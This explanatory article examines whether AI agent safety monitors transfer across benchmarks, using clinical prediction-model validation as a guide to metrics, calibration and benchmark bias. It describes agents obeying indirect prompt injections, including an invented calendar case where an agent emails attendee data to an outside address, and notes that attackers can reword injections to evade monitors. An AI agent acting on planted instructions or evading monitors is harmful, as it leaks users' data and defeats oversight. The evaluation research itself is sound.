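# Whether agent safety monitors transfer across tools, users and deployment settings

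## What agent monitors do, and how medicine tests a prediction model in a new place

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a web browser or an email account, over several steps. An agent safety monitor is a program, usually a second AI model, that reads the record of those steps and judges whether the agent did something unsafe. Some monitors can also block actions, and researchers often call these guardrails or guards. Developers mostly test monitors on a few published collections of labelled records. Companies then run them alongside other agents, with different tools and users, where the test results may not hold. Hospitals face an older version of this problem when they want to use a risk model that researchers built with data from another hospital's patients. Medical statisticians have developed fairly strict practices for deciding how far to trust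 such a model, and most of them also apply to monitors.

### One trace

In an invented example, a user asks an agent with access to a calendar and an email account to tidy next week's calendar. The agent calls the tool that lists events and gets nine back. The description of one event, a budget review, contains a sentence telling any AI assistant that reads it to email the attendee list to an outside address. The agent sends that email, deletes two duplicate events and replies that the calendar is tidy. Security researchers call the planted sentence an indirect prompt injection, because it reaches the agent through content the agent reads and not through its user. The record of the whole run (request, available tools, tool calls, tool outputs, reply) is called a trace.

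The final reply is harmless, so a filter that checked only replies would find nothing wrong. A monitor receives the whole trace as one long text, with a short instruction. AgentDoG, a monitor from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory described in *Agent DoG* (2026), is instructed to answer only "safe" or "unsafe", and a single unsafe action makes the whole trace unsafe. If the calendar agent had read the planted sentence and ignored it, the right answer would be "safe", so the monitor must determine whether the agent acted on the attack as well as detect it. This can be hard to judge. In a trace printed in *Agent DoG*, an agent finds a hidden command in a tool's output, writes that it will not execute it, and a little later sends screenshots to an unverified WhatsApp number anyway.

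Monitors also differ in when they run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, separates checks before, during and after execution. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built one monitor that can both audit finished traces and check a tool call before it runs. In the calendar case, a check before the email was sent could stop it, while a check afterward could only report it.

Some monitors return a number instead of a word, and a trace counts as unsafe if its score reaches a cut-off, called the threshold. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, by converting how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No" as its next word into a probability, with a threshold of 0.5. If a monitor gives the calendar trace a score of 0.62, somebody gets an alert when the threshold is 0.5 but not when it is 0.7.

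### Scoring a monitor against labels

Suppose people have labelled 100 traces, 20 of them unsafe, and a monitor has gone through them all.

| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The false-positive rate is the share of safe traces that the monitor flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The false-negative rate is the share of unsafe traces that it misses, here 4 of 20, or 20%. Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of unsafe traces that it flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 of 24, or 67%. The people who respond to flags will notice precision first, and it depends heavily on how common unsafe traces are.

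F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. From the table, it is 2 × 16 / (2 × 16 + 8 + 4), or 0.73. Papers on monitors often report it first, which is unfortunate because the formula ignores the 72 safe traces that the monitor correctly left alone. If "safe" is treated as the class to detect, the same table gives an F1 of 0.92. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) checked 32 measures against two requirements. Correct probabilities should earn the best expected score, and a measure should either be purely statistical or properly weigh the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure to fail both. In the *Agent DoG* results on ATBench, a trace collection that is half unsafe, the less accurate of two models got the higher F1. The general-purpose model Llama 3.1 8B called nearly everything unsafe and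 was right 49.6% of the time, with an F1 of 66.3 out of 100, while QwQ-32B was right 63% of the time, with an F1 of 43.1.

All these figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC does not. If every unsafe trace is paired with every safe one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the unsafe trace has the higher score. With unsafe traces at 0.9 and 0.4 and safe ones at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the unsafe trace scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This ability to rank is called discrimination, and it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 does not change the AUROC, even though no trace would then reach a threshold of 0.5.

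Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. Of the traces that score about 0.3, about 30% should turn out to be unsafe. A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. ADNEX, the example that Van Calster and colleagues use throughout, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women whose data were not used to develop it, it had an AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more of them had cancer than its probabilities implied. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, it missed 20 of 434 malignant tumours and put 164 of 460 benign ones in the high-risk group. That false-positive rate of 36% is high, but the threshold reflects a judgement that up to nine unnecessary extensive operations are acceptable for each one that a patient needed. A threshold of 0.5 would treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, and few people who give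 an agent access to their email would agree with that.

### From development to external validation

ADNEX is a clinical prediction model. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, describe such a model as essentially an equation that converts doctors' observations of a patient into the probability of an outcome. Diagnostic models estimate whether a condition is present, and prognostic models estimate whether an event will occur later. A monitor that reads a finished trace is closer to a diagnostic model.

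Researchers develop a model by fitting it to patients whose outcomes they know. Testing it on those same patients gives its apparent performance, which usually overstates how well it will do on new patients. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* with data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They fitted a model of death in hospital to repeated samples of 200 to 10,000 patients, and ten of the fourteen predictors were pure noise. The model fitted to all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815, but in small samples the apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

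Internal validation corrects for this with data from the same source, for instance by fitting the model on nine tenths of the patients, testing it on the rest, and rotating. Splitting one dataset at random is also internal validation, though researchers often call the two halves independent. A stricter variant, internal-external validation, leaves out one whole hospital at a time. External validation applies the finished model, unchanged, to data not used to build it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) does this with a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model was built on data from 2,188 patients in one American region of a large trial and tested on the trial's other 38,642 patients. The AUROC was 0.81, and the total number of deaths almost exactly matched the prediction. But the model predicted too many deaths among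 patients with an estimated risk above about 20%, for whom an estimate is most likely to change a decision.

Even an external test can be easy. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reproducibility, meaning that performance holds in a new sample from the same population or setting, from transportability, meaning that predictions stay accurate in a different but related one. In machine learning, these are called in-distribution and out-of-distribution generalisation. ATBench falls between the two as a test of AgentDoG. It uses a separate library of 2,292 tools, none of which appear in AgentDoG's training data, but the same pipeline generated its traces and the training data. A good score is evidence that AgentDoG works with unfamiliar tools, but much weaker evidence that it works on traces from someone else's agent.

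Medical researchers often don't follow their own field's advice on validation. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, report that fewer than half of new clinical models get an external validation, and that performance generally drops in those that do. They also read 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to contain an external validation, and found that only 50 stated specifically what kind of transfer was being tested. They want researchers to state the "validation gap", the difference between where a model was tested and where people mean to use it. Researchers who test agent monitors could start doing the same now.

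### Why no model is ever simply "validated"

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that the word "validated" should never be used without qualification, because populations and measurements differ, and both change over time.

Populations differ even among hospitals that do similar work. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere, and every model tested ranked patients better at the cancer centres. For a monitor, the population is whatever users ask the agent to do and whatever the agent encounters while doing it. *AgentAuditor* (2025) introduced ASSEBench, a collection of agent traces. Under the collection's more lenient labels, 58 of 81 email traces are unsafe, compared with 18 of 96 planning and scheduling traces. These shares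 depend on how the builders gathered the traces, so they are poor evidence of how dangerous email agents are. But they mean that a monitor's overall score on ASSEBench averages over quite different kinds of work, in proportions that no particular office will share.

The clearest case about measurement is a deep learning model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on factors such as the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from the circumstances of the scan. For an agent monitor, the equivalent of the scanner is the harness, the software that runs the agent's tools and records its steps. One harness may log the agent's reasoning while another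 logs only its tool calls. The input can vary even within a single comparison. Jiang and colleagues had to reformat traces for each guard, and for several guards they cut the middle out of long traces. The planted sentence in the calendar trace is in the middle, so a cut like this could remove it.

Even slow changes over time can make a prediction model inaccurate. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish data, it predicted 5.6% mortality at the start of a decade, when observed mortality was 4.1%, and 7.6% at the end, when observed mortality had dropped to 2.8%. Its AUROC showed no steady decline, so it still ranked patients roughly correctly by risk while its predicted probabilities became less accurate. Van Calster and colleagues think this pattern is typical and that calibration is more fragile than discrimination. An agent's developer can swap the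 underlying model in an afternoon, so drift that took ten years in heart surgery could plausibly happen within weeks in an agent product.

None of this is an argument against validation studies. Van Calster and colleagues want more of them, across many sites, with the variation between sites reported, and a local check before anyone relies on the model. Carrying that advice over to monitors requires a translation:

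| Medicine | Agent monitoring | In the calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Setting: one combination of tools, agent, users and rules | An assistant with calendar and email access in one office |
| Patient | Trace | The tidying run |
| Predictors | Contents of the trace | The request, the event list, the email call |
| Estimated risk | Monitor score | 0.62 |
| Outcome | Unsafe label | Unsafe, because the attendee list went to an outside address |

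### Where the match fails

Many monitors return only a verdict, not a probability as a clinical model does. Of the nine specialised guards that Jiang and colleagues compared, only ShieldGemma supplied a probability. Verdicts alone are enough to compute error rates, but not to compute an AUROC, check calibration or adjust a threshold. The lack of scores is partly a matter of habit, since anyone who can see a model's internal numbers can extract a score, as Jiang and colleagues did. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a monitor that takes its score from a model's internal states instead of a generated label. However, a score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a calibrated probability.

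Agent monitors also predict a less clear-cut outcome than death within 30 days, because whether a trace is "unsafe" is a judgement. Four AI models labelled the 500 traces of ATBench's first version and disagreed on 227, which then went to human experts. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people each judged 243 items from agent traces (whether the agent had noticed a risk, what kind of action it took, whether the action was safe). They were unanimous on 165, split two to one on 67, and gave three different answers on 11. ASSEBench gives each trace in its safety subset both a strict and a lenient label, and *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) puts the share of ambiguous traces, where the label depends on the standard, at about 10%. Medical outcomes can also depend on judgement. Seven radiologists looking for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays agreed fully on 52. Monitor research has the further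 problem that a model being tested may have helped to set the labels. Riley and colleagues recommend asking, as a standard quality question, whether the predictors were kept out of the definition of the outcome. In ATBench, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the four models that labelled the traces, and both were then tested as monitors. This gave them a large advantage on the 273 traces where all four labellers agreed, of which humans spot-checked a fifth.

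The attacker who wrote the sentence in the calendar entry can reword it until a monitor fails to flag it, so a false-negative rate measured on a fixed set of attacks probably understates how often the monitor would miss attacks in use. Tumours don't change their appearance in response to a hospital's use of ADNEX. The nearest equivalent in medicine is a useful model that makes its own predictions less accurate, because doctors treat the patients it marks as high-risk and prevent some of the predicted deaths. This changes the model's measured accuracy, but nobody is deliberately directing the change towards cases the model misses.

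The way cases are selected for a dataset also affects the precision measured on it. A case-control study picks people with and without a disease in whatever numbers suit the researcher, so the share of sick people in the study doesn't reflect the share in the population. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008) illustrate the effect in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, using 1,295 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. Of these patients, 289 (22%) had a clot. A blood test was abnormal in 271 of them and in 621 of the rest, so its precision was 30%. The researchers then drew samples with one patient without a clot for every patient with one. The test's error rates barely changed, but precision computed directly from such a sample would be about 60%, twice the true figure. They could correct for this because they knew what fraction of the patients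 without a clot they had drawn.

Trace collections are case-control samples in this sense. The unsafe shares below come from the versions of these collections that Jiang and colleagues used, and the last column gives the best F1 among the 20 systems in their main comparison. The column between them, calculated from their counts, gives the F1 of a monitor that flags every trace.

| Trace collection | Unsafe traces | F1 from flagging everything | Best F1 of 20 systems |
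|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 50.0% | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| ASSEBench | 54.6% | 70.6 | 88.1 |
| R-Judge | 56.5% | 72.2 | 90.8 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 65.4% | 79.1 | 62.8 |
| HINTBench | 82.2% | 90.2 | 98.6 |
| AgentHazard | 100.0% | 100.0 | 99.2 |

On OpenAgentSafety, all 20 systems scored a lower F1 than flagging every trace would, though flagging every trace would be useless in practice. On HINTBench, the small version of AgentDoG had an F1 of 90.25, which matches flagging every trace to two decimal places. Its F1 alone therefore doesn't show whether it could distinguish traces that should be flagged from those that shouldn't.

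The correction that Biesheuvel and colleagues used cannot be applied to a synthetic collection like ATBench. The pipeline decides whether a trace will be safe or unsafe before writing it, so the traces were not sampled from a larger population and there is no sampling fraction to recover. The safe traces are also unusual because, by design, they show the agent meeting a planted risk and fending it off. A false-positive rate measured on them covers only resisted attacks, whereas most of what a deployed monitor reads is presumably routine work. Biesheuvel and colleagues warn about the same problem in medicine, where the healthy comparison group can come from a different kind of patient. Estimating how often a real agent does something unsafe requires labelling a known fraction of a known set of its actual runs, which is what live-traffic review does.

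## How well results on one trace collection predict results on another

Scores from a synthetic collection could help a company choose a monitor if the monitors that do best on one collection also do best on others. The company can't use those scores to estimate how often its own agent will do something unsafe. Researchers have now tested enough monitors on enough collections to check roughly whether the same monitors do best across collections.

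### Twelve models on five collections

Zheng and colleagues tested their own monitor, StepGuard, and 11 other models on five collections. Three of the collections contain whole traces, which the monitor judges after the run has ended. R-Judge has 564 traces, averaging about 470 tokens (words or parts of words). ASSE Security, the security part of ASSEBench, has 762 traces in the version they used, and these are only a little longer. The current version of ATBench, which Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe in *ATBench*, has 1,000 traces, of which 497 are unsafe. They average 3,950 tokens, and in some of them a risk appears early but does harm only several turns later. ATBench also includes safe and unsafe variants of the same scenario, so the subject of a trace reveals little about whether it is safe.

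The other two collections contain single steps. The monitor sees the user's request, the history so far and one proposed tool call, and judges the call before it runs. Both collections come from TS-Bench, which Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) introduced in *ToolSafe*. They built it by running agents through existing safety tests and labelling each tool call. TS-Bench-Dojo draws on AgentDojo, a test in which the user's request is innocent but an attacker has planted instructions in material the agent reads. It has 1,220 steps, of which 352 (29%) are unsafe. TS-Bench-Harm draws on AgentHarm, in which the user asks for something malicious, such as fraud or harassment. Mou and colleagues labelled 315 of its steps "controversial", a category between safe and unsafe. Zheng and colleagues dropped those, which left 206 safe and 210 unsafe steps.

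The first four models below are general-purpose. The next three are content guards built to moderate prompts and replies in chat. The last five are for agents. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model | R-Judge | ASSE Security | ATBench | TS-Bench-Dojo | TS-Bench-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 91.3 | 65.9 | 93.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.2 | 92.6 | 63.5 | 94.6 | 71.3 |
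| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 84.6 | 57.0 | 86.6 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.2 | 62.9 | 56.4 | 83.0 | 73.1 |
| ProGuard | 63.5 | 57.3 | 54.2 | 70.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 50.4 | 60.6 | 53.2 | 71.1 | 80.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 73.0 | 82.2 |
| StepGuard | 89.2 | 88.6 | 71.2 | 95.7 | 73.8 |
| AgentDoG | 88.7 | 71.7 | 61.9 | 53.7 | 51.2 |
| ShieldAgent | 81.9 | 82.7 | 64.6 | 65.2 | 56.4 |
| TS-Guard | 78.6 | 79.2 | 56.6 | 91.7 | 76.2 |
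| Safiron | 53.5 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 76.8 | 53.8 |

Zheng and colleagues don't report how well one column predicts another, but their figures are enough to calculate it. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings and is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For the 12 models ranked on both R-Judge and ATBench, the squared differences add up to 50, so the correlation is 1 − 300/1,716, or 0.83. Safiron, which is tenth on R-Judge and fifth on ATBench, accounts for half of that 50.

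The same calculation for each of the other collections, using first accuracy and then F1, gives these correlations with R-Judge:

| Collection | Ranking by accuracy | Ranking by F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ASSE Security | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| ATBench | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| TS-Bench-Harm | −0.51 | −0.15 |

A good result on R-Judge is a fairly good sign that a monitor will do well on other collections of whole traces. It is a weaker and less certain sign for AgentDojo steps, and it doesn't help predict results on AgentHarm steps.

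Even when monitors rank in the same order on two collections, their scores don't carry over. GPT-5.4 is right on 92% of R-Judge traces and 66% of ATBench traces, and AgentDoG falls from 89% to 62%. The R-Judge error rate of about one in ten therefore badly understates how often these monitors are wrong on longer traces.

Small differences in rank also mean little, because the same model can get different scores on the same traces. Li and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 at 73.7% on ATBench, while Zheng and colleagues measured it at 65.9%. The two teams gave the model different instructions, which probably explains most of the 7.8-point gap. That gap is about twice the difference between second and sixth place in the ATBench column.

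### Why the best trace readers do badly on AgentHarm steps

Llama Guard 3 comes last on all three collections of whole traces but first on TS-Bench-Harm, where the models that do well on whole traces fall behind because of false alarms. We can estimate from a model's accuracy and F1 how many unsafe steps it caught and how many safe ones it flagged. On TS-Bench-Harm, GPT-5.4 must have flagged all 210 unsafe steps and about 130 of the 206 safe ones, while Llama Guard 3 flagged about 172 unsafe steps and only about 36 safe ones. AgentDoG's accuracy of 51.2% and F1 of 66.6 are close to the 50.5% and 67.1 it would have got by flagging every step.

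How well results carry over depends a lot on what each collection counts as unsafe. In AgentHarm, the danger is visible in the user's words, which is what a content guard looks for. In AgentDojo, the user asks for something harmless and the danger comes from a tool's output. Mou and colleagues counted controversial steps as unsafe and found that Qwen3Guard caught 85% of the unsafe steps in AgentHarm and 1.7% of those in AgentDojo. Its accuracy on TS-Bench-Dojo was 71%, the same as it would get by calling every step safe, and its F1 there was zero.

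Content guards also perform poorly on whole traces. In Li and colleagues' test, Qwen3Guard flagged two of the 497 unsafe ATBench traces (0.4%). *AgentDoG* attributes such results to developers training most of these guards on single prompts and short chats.

The false alarms are harder to explain. If a user asks an agent to harass somebody, the agent might begin by looking up the person's address. The lookup is harmless in itself, and a labeller who considers one step at a time might well call it safe. But Zheng and colleagues instructed the general-purpose models to mark an action unsafe if it "materially advances a harmful workflow", so a model that follows the instructions will flag the lookup. If many of the 206 safe steps are like this, then part of the negative correlation comes from different definitions of "unsafe", and GPT-5.4 is not really worse at spotting danger than Llama Guard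 3.

Zheng and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the agent guards had seen too few examples of openly harmful requests. To test it, they added 1,000 such examples to StepGuard's training data. Accuracy on TS-Bench-Harm rose by 8.3 points, while F1 on TS-Bench-Dojo fell by only 0.2. So missing training data was clearly part of StepGuard's problem. But the explanation doesn't fit AgentDoG nearly as well, because it had missed hardly any of the unsafe steps, compared with about 45 for StepGuard.

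### How much weight twelve models can bear

A few models account for most of the pattern. Without the three content guards, the correlation between R-Judge and TS-Bench-Harm is −0.03 instead of −0.51. Without AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, which flag too much when they judge single steps, R-Judge's correlation with TS-Bench-Dojo rises from 0.45 to 0.82. The difference between judging steps and judging traces can't fully explain the pattern either, because the same team built both halves of TS-Bench in the same format, and the correlation between them is 0.10.

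A standard approximation that treats the 12 models as an independent sample gives a range of about −0.2 to 0.8 for the true correlation with TS-Bench-Dojo, and about −0.8 to 0.1 for TS-Bench-Harm. The models are not independent, because at least eight are Qwen models from Alibaba or guards that other teams built from them. StepGuard is a further-trained copy of the Qwen3-4B in the table, and TS-Guard and ShieldAgent both started from Qwen2.5-7B.

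Small panels of models have already produced misleading correlations in this field. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared R-Judge with the original AgentHarm test, which scores a model on what it does as an agent. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising safe traces on R-Judge and avoiding harm on AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model correlation was also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when they left out one developer's models at a time.

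The broader finding that safety tests disagree is better supported, since it doesn't depend on any one correlation. Wang and colleagues found that a model could rank near the top on AgentHarm and near the bottom on R-Judge. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also found that four benchmarks ranked models differently, and linked this to differences in how they measure safety.

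Zheng and colleagues ran two further tests that show how much a monitor's accuracy depends on where the traces come from. In the first, they trained a version of StepGuard on only two of ATBench's eight sources of risk (malicious requests and instructions planted in outside content). On the other six, it was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight. The drop was small, but the training traces came from a generator that takes its tools and risk types from ATBench's design, so the test traces resembled them even when the risks were new.

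For the second test, they took 100 traces from a dataset NVIDIA had published and had people inspect each one. Half contained an unsafe action, a quarter contained a failed attack, and a quarter were ordinary work. StepGuard was right on 82, close to its average on the three collections of whole traces. AgentDoG was right on 57 and TS-Guard on 56, though they had scored 89% and 79% on R-Judge. A hundred traces is a small sample, but a lead of 25 is too large to be luck. This is probably the paper's best evidence that StepGuard's accuracy carries over to other people's traces, apart from the tests in which it blocked a live agent's actions. It also shows that other monitors can score well on R-Judge and much worse on another dataset.

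### Monitors away from their home benchmark

Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Policy-Compliant Agents*, built PolicyGuardBench to test whether monitors can tell when an agent breaks a policy. A policy is a written rule for an agent, such as "do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step". The researchers started with 733 recorded runs of a single web agent on five kinds of site, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. GPT-4o drafted policies from the runs, and the researchers kept 2,195 of them. They matched runs with policies to make about 60,000 pairs, of which 42.4% are violations. People labelled a sample of the pairs, and an AI model labelled the rest by imitating them.

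Wen and colleagues trained a monitor, PolicyGuard-4B, on part of this collection. To test it on kinds of site it hadn't seen, they trained it on four of the five kinds, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with each kind left out in turn. The average F1 was 93.2 on familiar kinds of site and 90.9 on unfamiliar ones, which they describe as robust transfer.

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same monitor on collections built by other people. DynaBench, the third collection below, also pairs a policy with something to judge, and its policies vary from case to case. The figures are F1 scores. The first row shows the score a monitor would get by flagging everything, calculated from the share of unsafe cases.

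| Monitor | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 66.4 | 59.5 | not calculated |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| DynaGuard | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

PolicyGuard-4B's F1 falls from 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench to 7.1 on ATBench, which means it caught roughly one unsafe trace in 25 on ATBench. In the opposite direction, AgentDoG scores 60.6 on PolicyGuardBench, barely above the score for flagging every trace. DynaGuard does no better on PolicyGuardBench, although it was also trained to follow written policies.

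PolicyGuard-4B's performance collapsed partly because the task changed. It was trained to compare a run with a written policy, and ATBench traces don't come with one. A company that bought it to enforce written rules might never notice the problem. But its published transfer result doesn't show how quickly performance can fall, because Wen and colleagues held out the shopping sites while keeping the same agent, the same action format, the same model to draft the policies and the same model to supply most of the labels. Versions of ATBench for particular agents, such as those in *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026), also share a generator with the original, so good results across them would need the same caution.

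### Training on several versions of one case

Pham and colleagues try to fix this with UniGuard. They argue that monitors fail because each learns a single format, but the same danger can appear in several. For example, intent to leak customer data might appear in a direct request, a tool call deep in a trace, or a message from one agent to another.

They took 1,000 cases from public collections of chat prompts and replies, and had an AI model rewrite each as a longer conversation, as agent traces and as traces of several agents working together. With the originals, this gave 8,482 training examples, which they used to retrain the smallest Qwen3Guard model (0.6 billion parameters) with three goals at once. Two of the three goals were to label each example correctly and to make the model's internal summaries of one case similar across formats but different from its summaries of other cases.

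The third concerned confidence. Suppose the model is 95% sure of its verdict on the trace version of a case but gives the correct label an average probability of only 60% on the other versions. Training ignores the first 0.05 of the 0.35 gap, squares the remaining 0.30 to get 0.09, and multiplies by 0.2, for a penalty of 0.018. Underconfidence of the same size would incur half that penalty, because its multiplier is 0.1. Pham and colleagues penalized overconfidence more because a confident mistake can let harm through, while an unconfident correct answer only sends a case to a human.

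The training raised average F1 on the three collections by 45 points over the original Qwen3Guard and reduced average calibration error from 43 points to 8. This error is the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, measured within groups of verdicts with similar confidence. Scores on ordinary prompts and replies hardly changed. Without the second training goal, F1 on ATBench would have been 42.6 instead of 66.4, and leaving the agent traces out of training also lowered it by four points.

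However, UniGuard's F1 on ATBench was 66.40, the same score as flagging all 1,000 traces. The original Qwen3Guard flagged very little, so a switch from almost never flagging to always flagging would produce the entire 57-point gain. A low calibration error doesn't rule this out, because on a collection that is half unsafe, a model that called every trace unsafe with 55% confidence would have an error of only about 5 points. There is some evidence that UniGuard learned more than that. When Pham and colleagues kept only the verdicts above a confidence cut-off, which covered 73% of ATBench, F1 rose to 75.0, so its confidence does carry information. Precision and recall would have settled the question, but they did not publish them. On PolicyGuardBench, UniGuard beat blanket flagging by about five points, a real but modest improvement.

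ATBench also resembled UniGuard's training data more than "unseen" suggests. Pham and colleagues' training traces cover 14 ways for an agent to fail, and ATBench's design also has 14. Several match almost word for word, such as "incorrect tool arguments" in the training list and "incorrect tool parameters" in StepGuard's version of the ATBench list. Pham and colleagues claim only that UniGuard handles new formats better. They say they have not shown that it is robust to new tools, policies or kinds of danger, and that synthetic traces may be simpler than real ones.

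One of their side experiments supports this caution. Adding training examples based on PolicyGuardBench's policies raised F1 on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3. F1 rose by only 0.4 points on DynaBench, which also tests written policies, and by 0.1 points on ATBench.

### Holding out whole datasets

The comparisons so far involve finished monitors that differ in size, training and instructions. Keeping the method fixed and changing only the training data gives a cleaner measure of how much performance drops on a new source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this for detectors of malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts in total. About 47% of the texts are malicious, including harmful requests, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and instructions hidden in emails and documents. The harmless texts range from general questions to business emails from Enron.

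Fomin used a simple detector called a linear probe. After a language model reads a text, the probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal values at its end and converts that sum into a probability that the text is malicious. Training the probe means finding the weights. Fomin tested it in two ways.

1. In ordinary cross-validation, he mixed all the datasets together and split the mixture into five parts. He trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated. Every test text came from a dataset that the probe had already seen.
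2. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, he removed one dataset completely, trained on all the others, and tested on the one he had removed. He repeated this for each dataset in turn (17 times, because he had merged two that were nearly the same).

This second procedure is the internal-external validation that medical researchers use, with datasets in place of hospitals.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the AUROC was 0.996 in the first test and 0.912 in the second. This means that the probe ranked 4 in 1,000 malicious-harmless pairs in the wrong order when its training data included the datasets, and 88 in 1,000 when it didn't. The AUROC dropped by 8.0 points for Gemma 3 27B, and by 15.4 and 16.5 points for two smaller Qwen models. Some of the drop may come from putting scores from 17 separately trained probes on one scale. This was hard to avoid because 11 of the 17 datasets are entirely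 malicious or entirely harmless, so AUROC can't be calculated for them individually.

Accuracy varied widely between individual datasets. For six of them, Fomin could compare accuracy on held-back texts when the rest of the dataset was used in training with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% for one dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% for another. The result also depended on the model being probed. When InjecAgent, which contains records of agents that encounter planted instructions, was left out of training, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

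Third-party detectors did no better on this material. One widely available detector of planted instructions raised few false alarms but caught only 8% of the attacks hidden in outside content and none of the openly harmful requests. Another caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82% of harmless texts.

### Dataset shortcuts

A probable reason for the gap is that a detector can learn to recognise where a text comes from. If every Enron email in the training data is harmless, the detector can learn to treat anything that looks like an Enron email as harmless, and may then miss an attack sent by email. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a text belonged to, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets are all malicious or all harmless, so identifying the source often reveals the label. But datasets that mix the two also showed a gap, of 12.5 points in accuracy,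 so single-class datasets aren't the only cause.

To find the clues, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern. A probe gives each feature a weight. Fomin retrained the probe with each dataset left out in turn, divided each feature's new weight by its weight in the probe trained on all the datasets, and kept the lowest ratio. For example, a feature might have a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, stay near 1.9 when any one of most datasets is left out, and drop to 0.06 when one particular dataset is left out. Its ratio would be 0.03, so nearly all its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin reports a real feature with a ratio that low.

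He called a feature a shortcut if it kept less than half its weight. Among the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The one-half cut-off is arbitrary, and stricter or looser ones gave shares from 14% to 56%. In the combined data, six of Llama's 14 shortcuts responded much more often to malicious texts than to harmless ones, so the usual check would have made them look like good evidence of an attack.

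When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. This result counts against the simplest version of the idea that the shortcuts cause the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that they do. He also tried seven standard remedies, including giving some training texts more weight, balancing the two classes, and penalising the detector for internal signals that identify the dataset. The best improved accuracy on unseen datasets by 0.7 points and the worst reduced it by 1.75.

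The most direct method performed worst. Fomin erased the directions in the model's internal numbers that best identify the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset of email attacks and fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Apparently some of the information that identifies the dataset also identifies attacks, so a detector can't discard the first without losing some of the second. A better method may well separate them, since Fomin says his tuning was not exhaustive.

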